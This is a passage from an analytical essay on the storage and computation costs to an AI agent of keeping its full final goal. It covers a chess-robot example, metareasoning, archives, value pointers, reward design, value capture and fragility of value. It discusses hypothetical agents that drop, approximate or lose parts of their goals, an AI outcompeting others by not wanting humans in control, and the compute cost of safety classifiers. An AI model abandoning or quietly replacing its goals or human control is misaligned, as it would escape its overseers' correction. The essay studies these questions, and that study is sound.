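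Sunehag also points out that getting a result with less work can require a much longer description. Chess programmers have computed the outcome of every position with up to seven pieces, and their tables take up about 18 TB, although every entry follows from a few pages of rules. An agent that shortens its goal to save memory may therefore need more computation.

The total cost of evaluation, T, is the number of evaluations, n, multiplied by the cost of each, e:

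T = n × e

Planning can make n very large. Suppose the robot has 20 GB of memory, and its goal, which covers chess, checkers, the safety of spectators and much else, takes up 0.2 MB, or 0.001% of that memory. The robot plans four steps ahead with 20 options at each step, so it considers 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000 = 168,420 situations before it acts. Predicting each situation takes a million operations, and scoring it against the whole goal takes nine million. At a trillion operations a second, the decision takes 1.7 seconds, and 1.5 of those are spent on scoring.

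If it scored only one situation per decision, applying the goal would take nine microseconds. If it looked one step further ahead, applying the goal would take about 30 seconds. The size of the goal and the time for a single evaluation are the same in all three cases.

Hibbard's definition of an ideal agent has the same structure. A history h is a sequence of actions and observations, u(h) is its utility, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. If the agent takes action a after history h, the chance that it then observes o is ρ(o | ha). The values are

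v(h) = u(h) + γ maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

The first line adds the utility of the present history to the discounted value of the best next action. The second averages over everything the agent might observe after that action. Each observation extends the history, and the first line applies again to the longer history. With ten actions and ten possible observations at each step, an agent looking five steps ahead has to compute utilities for ten billion histories. Hibbard concluded that an agent with limited resources has to compute approximations.

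Part of this work is predicting where the robot's options lead, which it has to do whatever its goal. Hibbard noted that the resources needed to find the best model of the environment grow exponentially with the length of the agent's history. If the old checkers clause accounts for 1 per cent of the robot's scoring, deleting it would shorten each decision by only 0.9 per cent. To convert that saving into utility, the robot needs to know how much utility extra computation adds. There is good evidence for chess, where work by Ferreira, cited by Hibbard, found an approximate relation between a program's rating and how far ahead it searches. A robot could therefore predict the benefit of a faster search before making any change.

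### What AI systems spend on consulting values

For current AI models, much of the work of applying a value document happens during training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to generate synthetic data and rank responses. After training, the values are part of the weights, so a reply requires no separate computation to consult them. OpenAI is also exploring new training methods to help its models internalize the Model Spec's principles, according to CNA.

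Not having to reread such a document can save considerable computation. Willison puts the constitution at more than 35,000 tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes one at a time. That is over ten times as long as Claude Opus 4.5's published system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation.

According to Sunehag, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In 88 hours, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If an agent had reread a document as long as Claude's constitution before each message, the agents would have processed another 95 billion tokens, nearly three-quarters as many as they wrote. If they had reread it after every thousand tokens of output, they would have processed about 4.6 trillion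 more tokens, 35 times their output. A model usually reads text more efficiently than it writes it, because it can process many tokens at once, so the extra reading would have added less to the project's cost than these token counts suggest. Storing a separate copy of the document for each of the 10,000 agents would have taken only 2 GB.

A separate system that checks a model's work does use extra computation each time it runs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that read a written policy and reason about whether content breaks it. The company wrote that this kind of safety reasoning had used as much as 16 per cent of total computing power for some of its launches. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained filters on written rules about permitted and forbidden content, mainly to stop people from extracting dangerous scientific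 information. The filters added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model, although Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a redesigned version added only about 1 per cent.

Judging an answer also takes more computation when there are more standards to apply. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI models, Arora and colleagues had doctors write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten for each. A second model graded every answer on each of its criteria separately. If the grader has to read the whole conversation each time, grading an answer on ten criteria takes about ten times as much computation as grading it on one. A reward model, which learns to predict the answers that people prefer, instead gives the whole answer a single score. But if it has as many weights as the model it judges, scoring a text takes about as much arithmetic as writing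 it did.

Developers can keep n down by checking only a sample of what a model does. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec. The number of evaluations then depends on the size of the test, not on how many people use the model. The form of the values also matters. Askell and colleagues generally preferred judgement to strict rules because it adapts better to new situations, but they accepted that violations of a clear rule are easier to identify. They were not writing about computation, but a rule that is easier to check will often take less computation to check.

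These examples all come from training or supervising a model. None measures the computation an agent uses to apply its own final goal, which nobody has been able to isolate in a large model. They do show that comparing behaviour with a written standard can use a noticeable share of a computing budget, even when the standard takes up almost no storage. Most of the checks cover only a narrow part of what developers want, and checking for everything they want would presumably take more computation.

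### When to stop computing

An agent does not have to apply every part of its goal to every plan. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, treated each computation as an action with its own costs and benefits. The agent has a current best choice, a, and considers a computation that might lead it to choose a different action, a′. The value of the computation is

V = E[U(a′) − U(a)] − K

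E is the expected value over the possible results of the computation, and K is the utility the agent gives up by using the time and other resources. Under rational metareasoning, the agent keeps computing only while some further computation has V above zero, and then acts.

For example, the chess robot has to choose between two tournaments. On a quick estimate, tournament A is worth ten wins and tournament B nine. Working out how the old checkers clause applies to B would use computation worth 0.1 wins, and there is a 10 per cent chance that B would turn out to be worth 12. The expected improvement is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 wins, so the calculation is worthwhile. If the chance were only 2 per cent, the expected improvement would be 0.04 wins, and the robot should enter tournament A without consulting the clause.

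An agent gains nothing from a computation that cannot change its choice, however much it cares about the subject. The robot that values a medieval chess set in a distant museum should therefore never compute how its plans affect the set, since it already knows that they don't. This greatly weakens the case for deleting idle parts of a goal, because an agent that reasons this way already avoids most of the processing that deletion would save. It still has to store those parts and decide whether to consult them, but the robot can start considering the chess set again if its plans begin to affect the museum.

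Because estimating V also takes computation, Russell and Wefald estimated the benefit of one computation at a time, as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. They applied the method to game-playing programs, which used it to choose the line of play to examine next. The method can stop the agent's reasoning too early when two computations would change its choice only if it did both. For example, before entering a tournament, the robot might need to find out both that the hall has only one exit and that the organizers expect a large crowd. Because neither fact alone would change its choice, it may look into neither, and its concern for the spectators' lives will then have no effect on its decision. The parts of a goal that affect a choice only after several steps of reasoning are the most likely to seem not worth consulting.

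### Where the costs could be large

The Arduino Uno, a small circuit board popular with hobbyists, has 32 kilobytes of memory for programs. Claude's constitution would take up six times that, not counting the program needed to interpret it. An agent on such a device would have to leave out most of a complex goal, regardless of what it might lose.

Even large computers can be too slow for very fast decisions. A computer that does a trillion operations a second can do only a million in a microsecond, a ninth of what the robot in the example needs to score one situation. Using a distant computer doesn't solve the problem, because a signal through optical fibre takes about ten milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back. An agent that has to act within a millisecond can therefore use only nearby hardware.

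An agent might also spread itself over many tiny machines. Each machine brings its own memory, so the share taken up by the goal depends on how much memory each machine has, not on the number of machines. A goal the size of the genome would fill 78 per cent of the memory of a machine with 1 GB. Something similar happens in the human body, which has more than 20 trillion red blood cells. As they mature, these cells expel their nuclei, which leaves more room for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. They can then neither divide nor make new proteins, and they last about four months. The body can manage without the genome in these cells because other cells keep all of it and continue to produce replacements.

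The goals that would take the most computation to apply are those that require a big simulation, such as the goal of doing whatever people would want after thinking about it for a year. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance. At that rate, simulating a year of one person's thought takes about 3 × 10²² operations. The data centre with 100,000 chips can do roughly 5 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second, so it would finish the simulation in about a minute. Consulting that person on each of the 168,420 situations in the robot's search would take about four months, and consulting eight billion people about a single plan would take 16,000 years. The goal itself fits in one sentence, so an agent would save almost no memory by storing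 a shorter version, and would need a way to estimate the answer with less computation.

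## Ways to save the cost without giving up the goal

Deletion is permanent, so before an agent deletes part of its goal, it should check whether a reversible method would save nearly as much. Suppose another method frees s units of resources and brings an expected loss of ℓ, from delays or occasional mistakes. Deletion is the better choice only if

λ(c − s) > pL − ℓ

For the old checkers variant, deletion was worth half a win on average, because the freed memory would bring two extra wins and the expected loss was 1.5. Suppose the robot can instead move the rules to a disk, losing 0.02 wins over its life by doing so. If nobody revives the game, the robot gains 1.98 wins. If the game comes back, the robot copies the rules into memory again and gives up the extra openings. With a 10 per cent chance of a revival, the disk is worth about 1.8 wins, more than three times as much as deletion. Using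 the disk is also slightly better than waiting a year before deleting, and the robot doesn't need to learn within a year whether the revival has succeeded.

### Compression and archives

Lossless compression rewrites a goal in fewer bits without changing its content. Ordinary programs shrink plain English to about a third of its size, which would take Claude's constitution from 0.2 MB to about 0.07 MB. They do this by using patterns in the text, and preferences have patterns too. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) compares two ways of storing preferences among N bundles of goods. An agent could store the right choice for every pair, which takes N(N − 1)/2 entries, or store one number per bundle and pick the bundle with the higher number, which takes N entries. For 1,000 bundles, that is 499,500 entries against 1,000, and the agent makes the same choices either way.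 The shorter form works only because the preferences contain no cycles such as the traveller's between Memphis, New York and Chicago.

Once compression has used all the patterns in a goal's description, it can't shorten the description further without losing information. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every file without loss. Compression also doesn't reduce the computation needed to evaluate the goal. The agent has to unpack the goal before using it, and if it keeps an unpacked copy in memory to avoid unpacking it again, it saves no memory.

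An archive keeps the full text on slow, cheap storage and leaves a short index in fast memory. Amazon's cheapest archive service costs about a tenth of a cent per GB a month, against 2.3 cents for the standard service, but can take twelve hours to return a file. The robot can wait that long for the clause about the old checkers variant, since a game takes months to come back into fashion, but not for the clause about spectators' lives, because a fire leaves it only minutes to act. It should choose what to archive by how quickly it might need each clause, as well as how often.

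The index is the weak point. If it lists the checkers clause only under "invitations to play", the robot will fetch the clause when someone invites it to play, but perhaps not when a museum asks whether to throw away the last surviving board. An unfetched clause has no effect on the decision, just as if the robot had deleted it, though the robot can still find it later. The goal that stays in memory must also commit the robot to following the archived text. Otherwise the robot may come to regard that text as a record of what it used to value, and stop storing it.

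### Pointing to values instead of storing them

An agent could also store directions for finding the values instead of the values themselves. "Do what these people would want on reflection" takes up less than 50 bytes. An agent with a complex goal may need such directions anyway. Petersen (2016) argued in *Superintelligence as superethical* that nobody can write a complex final goal into a machine in advance, so the machine must learn the details. Even the goal of making as many paperclips as possible leaves open whether staples count, whether a 20-nanometre clip counts, and whether a clip has to be usable in a world with no paper left. Showing the machine a sample and asking for more like it doesn't settle these questions, because the machine still has to know in which respects a copy should resemble the sample.

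Learning a final goal runs into what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If an agent changes its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary, and the agent has learned nothing. Petersen proposes that the agent start with a vague goal and make it more specific by making its beliefs, plans and possible goals fit together. He thinks this standard, coherence, has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal itself.

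He reads a proposal by Daniel Dewey, which Bostrom adopted, as reasoning of this kind. The agent considers several candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and so on, and weights each by the probability that it is the right one:

Ū(o) = Σᵢ P(Uᵢ | o) × Uᵢ(o)

Suppose the chess robot's designers tell it to value "the games we care about". The robot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they care about the old checkers variant, in which case reviving the variant would be worth 15 chess wins. It should value reviving the variant at 1.5 wins until it learns more.

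Whether a pointer preserves the robot's goal depends on what that goal was. If its final goal was always to do what its designers want, it can safely erase what it has learned about their wishes as long as it can ask them again. But if it values chess and checkers for their own sake, replacing both with a pointer to the designers would change its goal. If the designers then took up bridge, the robot would pursue bridge instead, which would be a heavy loss by its present standards.

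A pointer takes little memory but can take an enormous amount of computation to follow. Bostrom called Dewey's scheme "wildly computationally intractable", and Petersen added that it is a mystery how anyone would specify the standard that sets the probabilities. The people it points to can also die, disagree or change their minds, and an agent that stored only the pointer would have no record of what they wanted before. The agent might even change their minds itself to make their wishes easier to satisfy. The pointer would have to specify whose wishes count and as of what date, and each detail makes it longer.

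Petersen hoped that an agent seeking coherence would come to respect its designers' intentions and, eventually, everyone's goals. He put the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard had already pointed out that someone could coherently aim to maximize suffering, and Petersen's answer depends on several further claims about personal identity. He acknowledged that his argument doesn't cover goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as making clips of a certain alloy, shape and size. An agent with such a goal has nothing left to learn about what it wants. So an agent that simplifies an unfinished goal into a precise one also ends the inquiry that might have led it to restore what it cut.

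### Cheap estimates, alarms and helpers

Learned estimates of value reduce the computation needed to apply a goal, which is usually a bigger problem than the memory needed to store it. Robson gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Like other chess programs, it gave a rough score to the positions it reached. The weights in such a score could come from statistical analysis of many complete games, so that each weight reflects how much a piece or feature adds to the chance of winning. Animals also do well with simple rules. In an experiment Robson cites, great tits chose between two sources of reward with unknown chances of success and came within 5 per cent of the best possible result, although the exact solution to such problems is often extremely complicated.

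Even a very coarse estimate can be useful. In one of Robson's models, an agent chooses between two options whose values come from the same random distribution, but it can see only which band each value falls into. If both fall into the same band, it has to guess. With N dividing lines placed so that every band is equally likely, the chance of choosing the worse option is

1 / (2(N + 1))

One line at the median gives an error rate of 25 per cent, nine lines give 5 per cent and 99 lines give 0.5 per cent. Most of these errors are small, because the agent confuses only values in the same band. Errors can be large in the lowest and highest bands, where the values may have no limit. An agent with a few broad bands might put a spoiled tournament and a fatal fire together in the lowest one.

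To guard against this, the agent can add a quick test that makes it use the full goal when a situation looks unusual. The robot that takes 1.7 seconds over a decision spends about 1.5 of them scoring 168,420 situations against its whole goal. If it switched to a rough estimate that needed a hundredth of the computation, including the test, and the test sent one situation in a thousand to the full goal, a decision would take about 0.19 seconds. By comparison, deleting the old checkers clause would have made the decision less than 1 per cent faster. Even if a more sensitive test sent one situation in ten to the full goal, a decision would take only 0.33 seconds.

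People may have an alarm of this kind. Robson describes an experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues in which people drew cards from four decks. Two decks gave small gains with occasional moderate losses and made money on average. The other two gave somewhat larger gains but occasional very large losses, and lost money overall. People without brain damage started to favour the good decks before they could say why, and by then their skin was reacting to the bad ones. People with damage to a region at the front of the brain had no such reaction and kept drawing from the bad decks even after they understood why those decks were bad.

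An alarm can miss situations that are unusual in ways it doesn't measure. One that detects smoke and large crowds won't react if the organizers start paying out prize money stolen from a charity, because the hall and the boards look the same as before. The clauses an agent is most likely to drop matter in situations nobody has thought of, so designers can't test the alarm on those situations beforehand.

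Delegation saves resources by giving different parts of the goal to different subsystems. The robot could have one helper for openings, another for travel and a third for safety. The travel helper wouldn't need the rules of chess, and all three could work at once. But the parts of a goal often interact. The travel helper, which has no safety information, might choose a hall that is cheap and close to the station but has only one exit. The robot therefore needs a coordinator with enough of the full goal to have the safety helper check the hall, and the coordinator has to spend some time checking work that delegation was meant to spare it.

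### Simple rules with a full standard in reserve

Moral philosophers have proposed similar arrangements for people. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that does the most for everyone's well-being, but nobody can calculate that before every decision. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles, such as keeping promises and telling the truth. At the critical level, they use the utilitarian standard to select those principles and settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, who would need only the critical level, and a "prole" who could use only the intuitive one. Real people fall between the two and have to judge when to think critically.

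Following Hare's principles saves time and can also lead to better choices. In the middle of an argument, someone who works out the consequences of a lie may give too much weight to his own convenience and conclude that the lie is harmless. He may do better by the utilitarian standard if he follows the rule against lying. Similarly, a limited agent in a hurry may serve its full goal better by using a good approximation than by applying the goal directly.

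Peter Railton's sophisticated consequentialist uses the full standard even less. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Railton described a man named Juan who looks after his wife because he loves her, without calculating whether his care does the most good. Juan still counts as a consequentialist, someone who judges conduct by its results, because he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. An AI that worked this way would use very little computation consulting its full goal. But it would need some way to find out that its habits had started to fail, and a motive like Juan's love for his wife would not give it one.

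Bernard Williams objected to Hare that people can't both treat their deepest commitments as useful devices and live by them. On his view, someone who regards loyalty as a rule of thumb isn't fully loyal to his friends. Software may avoid this problem if one process acts on a simplified goal while another keeps the full goal. But a system that learns both in the same network may be no better than people at keeping them separate.

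Neither Hare nor Railton recommended giving up the full standard. But *Reasons and Persons* (Derek Parfit, 1984) discusses moral theories that would be "self-effacing", meaning that people might get better results by the theory's own standard if they stopped believing it. If the same can be true of a limited agent and its final goal, keeping the full goal as the agent's final standard could have greater drawbacks than the alternatives discussed so far suggest.

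### When a different goal gives better results

The strongest evidence for a real change of goal comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Designers usually reward the agent for exactly what they want it to achieve. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that when an agent's planning, perception or learning is limited, designers can often get more of what they want by giving it a reward that differs from their own goal.

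In their first experiment, a simulated bird moves around a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and the worm may be up to eight steps away. When it is out of planning range, every plan has the same value, so the bird wanders at random. The alternative reward was

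R = β₁ × E + β₂ × (1 − 1/k)

E is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second term therefore rewards the bird for trying something it hasn't done recently, which makes its search more systematic. Sorg and colleagues tested the bird with many values of β₁ and β₂ and chose the values that led it to eat the most worms.

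The bonus helped birds with intermediate planning ranges, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further. It made no difference to a bird that didn't plan, which acted at random under any reward. It also didn't help a bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead, because that bird already behaved optimally under the designer's reward. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without limits would never need a different reward.

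The next three experiments limited the agent's knowledge instead. In one, the bird couldn't see the worm until reaching it and didn't remember where it had looked. In another, it had to cross or go around a dark room in which it couldn't tell two locations apart. In the third, a giant fan blew it away from the worm, but its model of the world didn't connect the wind's direction with the worm's position. The results below are averages over 200 trials of 200,000 steps, converted to worms eaten per 1,000 steps. The reference agents are one that remembers where it has looked, the best one that avoids the dark room, and the optimal one in the wind.

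| Limitation | Acting at random | Designer's reward | Best alternative reward | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm out of sight | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Wind | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

When the worm was out of sight, the bird with the designer's reward ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate about 1,200. The first bird probably kept going back to where it had last eaten, because it had no other experience of finding food. But a new worm never appears there until the bird has eaten somewhere else. The bonus for untried actions led the bird into the other corridors.

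The bird with the designer's reward kept entering the dark room and coming out on the same side, apparently expecting to come out on the other side sometimes. The best alternative reward included a penalty for actions whose results the bird predicted badly, so the bird took the longer way around. The reward that Sorg and colleagues had tuned for the dark room also worked well in the wind, where the bird ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps. Their fifth experiment used a standard problem in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line. A reward for the height of the tip helped the agent learn faster at every level of detail except the coarsest.

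These large gains came from adding to the goal. The designer's reward in the bird experiments was one point per worm, and every successful alternative added terms to it. Those terms gave the bird information about where to look and what to avoid that it couldn't work out for itself. This made the goal more useful to an agent with limited knowledge, so the experiments give little support to deleting parts of a goal.

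Sorg and colleagues also kept the designer's goal throughout, using the number of worms eaten to choose among the rewards. In a follow-up, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method that adjusts the agent's reward in small steps during its life, based on its experience. An agent could combine the two roles by planning with one reward, as a working approximation, and keeping the original goal to judge the results. However, it would have to judge its success with the same senses that limited it as a planner, whereas a separate designer may observe more than the agent does, as in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a mathematical treatment of what rewards can express.

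### Why animals have so many desires

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues applied the same idea to evolution, which favours desires that lead to reproductive success. Animals want food, warmth and sex instead of simply wanting descendants, even though only descendants matter for natural selection. A mouse that wanted only descendants would have to work out how each meal affected its chances of having them, and it lacks the foresight to do that.

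Robson explained why wanting only descendants would work badly even for an animal that could learn. An animal has few offspring, so if it judged each food by how many offspring followed, it would have too little evidence and would often be wrong. If it judges food by how much it gets to eat, it can learn from every meal. An inherited taste reflects what helped many ancestors to reproduce, which is far more experience than any single animal could have.

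Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, worked out how strong such a desire should be. In their model, an agent decides once whether to accept an option, such as a meal. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and its probability is p if the agent accepts and q if it refuses. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and the act of eating is worth y. Let Δ be the true difference, p − q, and let δ be the agent's estimate of it. The agent eats if y + δ is above zero. The value of y that gives the best chance of success satisfies

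E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The pleasure of eating, y, should make the agent indifferent between eating and refusing exactly when the two are equally good on average. This pleasure is useful only to correct for the agent's mistakes in reading its evidence. If the agent reads its evidence correctly, y is zero, and the agent does best by caring only about success.

In one example, refusing food always has a one-in-three chance of success, but the agent's estimate of that chance is random, anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent correctly judges the chance of success from eating. When it thinks the two options are equal, eating is better by one-sixth on average. The best correction is y = 1/3, so the pleasure of a meal should be worth a third as much to the agent as success. Samuelson and Swinkels also found that the less informative an agent's beliefs are, the stronger the desire should be. They suggested that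 this is why people can't go more than a few seconds without blinking, since people are unlikely ever to have reliable evidence that not blinking would be a good idea.

Better beliefs would remove the need for these corrections, but natural selection can't easily produce them. Samuelson and Swinkels pointed out that small mutations can slightly increase an animal's taste for carrots, whereas built-in knowledge of vitamin A would require a far more complicated brain. They estimated that a summary of current nutritional knowledge would run to thousands of pages and probably still be less useful than people's tastes. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, also mentioned limits on calculation as a possible reason for utility functions to be simpler than the evolutionary objective.

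Those utility functions are simpler to apply, but they aren't necessarily shorter. "Leave as many descendants as possible" is a very short goal that takes an impossible amount of computation. Hunger, thirst, fear and affection would take far more space to describe, but an animal can act on them at once. As in the bird experiments, the goal is longer but takes less computation. An AI that knows its beliefs are unreliable can also correct the beliefs and leave the goal alone, which natural selection could not do.

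Evolution also shows what can happen when nothing keeps the original standard. Contraception lets people enjoy sex without having children, and most people who use it don't think they are making a mistake. They never had the goal of maximizing their number of descendants, so they have no reason to correct their desires when those desires stop leading to more descendants.

### Other practical reasons to change a goal

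Bostrom's category of storage and processing costs may be too narrow if changing a goal can improve an agent's planning as well as free its memory. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested widening the category in a discussion on the forum LessWrong that followed Anna Salamon's post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* A VNM-agent, named after von Neumann and Morgenstern, has a fixed utility function and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

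Salamon doubted that every mind would become a VNM-agent as it grew more intelligent. The arguments that it would, including those for protecting one's goals, rely on simplifying assumptions that she compared to the frictionless planes in physics textbooks. For example, one decision theory she mentioned assumes that thinking uses no significant energy. She guessed that there might be several stable patterns for a mind, each of which reinforces itself for a while. Her tentative example was an economy, which gets better at achieving things over time. It has no fixed utility function, because money and influence keep moving between people with different goals. She knew of no mathematics showing how an economy protects itself from thieves and invaders, but she also knew of none showing how a VNM-agent holds together.

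Byrnes replied that, other things being equal, agents that care only about the distant future will outcompete agents that also care about other things. An AI that wants only future paperclips will make more of them than one that also wants humans to stay in control. Salamon wasn't sure. She imagined a mind whose only goal is to map one branch of mathematics. This mind might need results from other branches, and supervising researchers takes resources, so it might do better to create researchers who love mathematics in general and let them work unsupervised.

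Byrnes then proposed broadening storage and processing costs to cover any practical consideration about making the algorithm work well. That would include Salamon's example of the mathematicians and the effort an agent spends controlling itself, such as a dieter's struggle not to give in. The saving λc in the condition for deletion would then represent the whole practical advantage of having a different goal, which could be large even for an agent with plenty of memory.

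The broader category makes goal change more plausible, but it also includes cases where the original goal survives. The mind that creates the mathematicians still wants to map its own branch. It has delegated work to agents with different goals, and it gives up its own goal only if they take over. Byrnes thought some of these pressures would affect powerful AI less than people, because an AI could modify itself in ways that people can't. Salamon answered that self-modification can't remove mathematical limits. For example, checking a proof may still be easier than finding one. She left open whether a mind that keeps making discoveries could, with a worthwhile amount of effort, anticipate them well enough to stop them from upsetting its goals.

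### How an approximation can take over

An agent can also lose a goal without deciding to give it up. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how people with rich or still developing values adopt a simplified version of those values from their surroundings, and that version then dominates their reasoning (see also Nguyen in Daily Nous, *Value Capture in Philosophy*, 2026).

Nguyen's opening example is a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step goals. He guessed they had never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear and always available, and they had no comparable number for the opera. He also cites sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's study of a magazine's rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings,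 prospective students had to compare schools with different missions, which often led them to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most seemed to assume they should attend the highest-ranked school that would admit them.

People can use a proxy without letting it replace the full goal. Nguyen accepts that people need simple targets, and he doesn't count it as value capture if someone uses a step count to get fit, asks after a few months whether they feel better, and changes the target if they don't. That person still judges the target by their fuller idea of health, just as an agent can work from an approximation while keeping the full goal in reserve.

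But an agent that keeps its full goal can still misapply it. In what Nguyen calls application capture, a scholar still says she values truth and understanding, but she now judges each article by its citations and the journal's rank. An AI could likewise keep a perfect archive of its original goal but interpret the text using standards it learned from its approximation. Checking the stored text for errors wouldn't reveal this, so the agent would also need a record of how the original goal applied to particular cases, made before it began to rely on the approximation.

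Warnings are not a reliable safeguard either. When the United Nations published its Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, it included a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, most readers ignored the report, and governments came to care intensely about their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it.

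A more promising safeguard is to compare the approximation with the full goal on randomly chosen decisions. If the two disagree on 1 per cent of decisions, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one disagreement. If the robot that decides in 0.19 seconds rechecks one decision in a hundred with its full goal, and each check takes 1.5 seconds, its average decision time rises by only about 8 per cent. Random checks will probably miss a disagreement that occurs once in a million decisions, so the robot should also check every decision in which lives or large losses could be at stake.

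The agent may still stop checking. If it values each check only by the chance of improving the current decision, 99 checks in 100 will seem wasted. Most of the benefit comes from correcting the approximation for every later decision, which the agent will miss if it estimates the value of one computation at a time. To keep the approximation from replacing the full goal, the agent has to count that benefit or make the checks a fixed rule that its everyday estimates can't override.

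## What is lost when parts of human values are dropped

The condition for deleting part of a goal compares the saving with L, the loss if that part is missing when it matters. For the chess robot's old checkers clause, L was 15 wins. If the goal is human values, some writers think L could be nearly everything of value, even if only one part in hundreds is missing. Others think this is true only if the agent pursues its goal very hard and nobody can correct it.

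### Two claims about human values

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that no short description captures human values, an idea he called complexity of value. *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI and mathematics, illustrates the claim with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. The article argues that nobody could encode this list in a page of code. Even a single item such as friendship probably has no simple definition that separates its valuable forms from its worthless ones. The article concedes that nobody can prove the claim without first settling what makes anything valuable.

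Fragility of value is the claim that leaving out one part of human values could destroy most of the worth of an optimised future. This doesn't follow from complexity alone. A goal might have a thousand parts that each contribute a thousandth of the total, in which case dropping one would lose very little.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagined a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. A second mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care what they are about, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so there is nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this last case was possible. He claimed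 that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

People go on wanting novelty even after they have found out what they like best. Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored in this way, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. An agent with a million days ahead of it might spend a thousand of them sampling experiences and the other 999,000 repeating the best one.

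Another reply is that a future without human values might still be full of alien beings who find their own lives worthwhile. Yudkowsky said he would welcome such a future. But wanting a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and an agent that only wants paperclips has no reason to create one.

*Value is Fragile* mostly states a conclusion. Yudkowsky wrote that the supporting arguments were spread across about three-quarters of his earlier posts. In 2011 he set some of them out in a conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, and a longer version, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. One proposal he criticized was Hibbard's early plan to build an AI that learns to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language and then tries to bring it about. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill space with tiny smiling faces. He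 concluded that an AI should learn human values in detail and inherit them, because no simple design would be enough.

One way to make the fragility claim precise is to treat value as a product:

V = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

The value of the future can be modelled as a product of factors, each measuring from 0 to 1 how well the future does in one respect. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays about how good the future could be, discusses value of this kind under the heading "Eutopia is fragile". With ten factors at 0.8 each, the product is only about 0.11, and if any factor is zero, so is the product. If value were the average of the factors instead, the same ten would give 0.8, and losing one entirely would lower the average to 0.72. Whether human values are fragile depends largely on which formula is closer to the truth.

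### An optimiser uses up what its goal omits

An agent that places no value on something may still have a reason to interfere with it, because most things that people value take up space, money, energy or time that the agent could use. If the chess robot stops caring about the spectators' lives, it gains by renting a cheaper hall without fire exits and spending the savings on chess books.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a formal version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s₁ to s_L. A human cares about all of them, so the human's utility U(s), which is continuous, rises whenever any attribute rises. The world can't have unlimited amounts of everything, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ.

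The human can change the world only through a robot. The robot's goal, the proxy utility function, covers only J of the L attributes. From the starting state, the robot moves the world through feasible states and, in the long run, raises proxy utility as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed nothing else about how the robot works.

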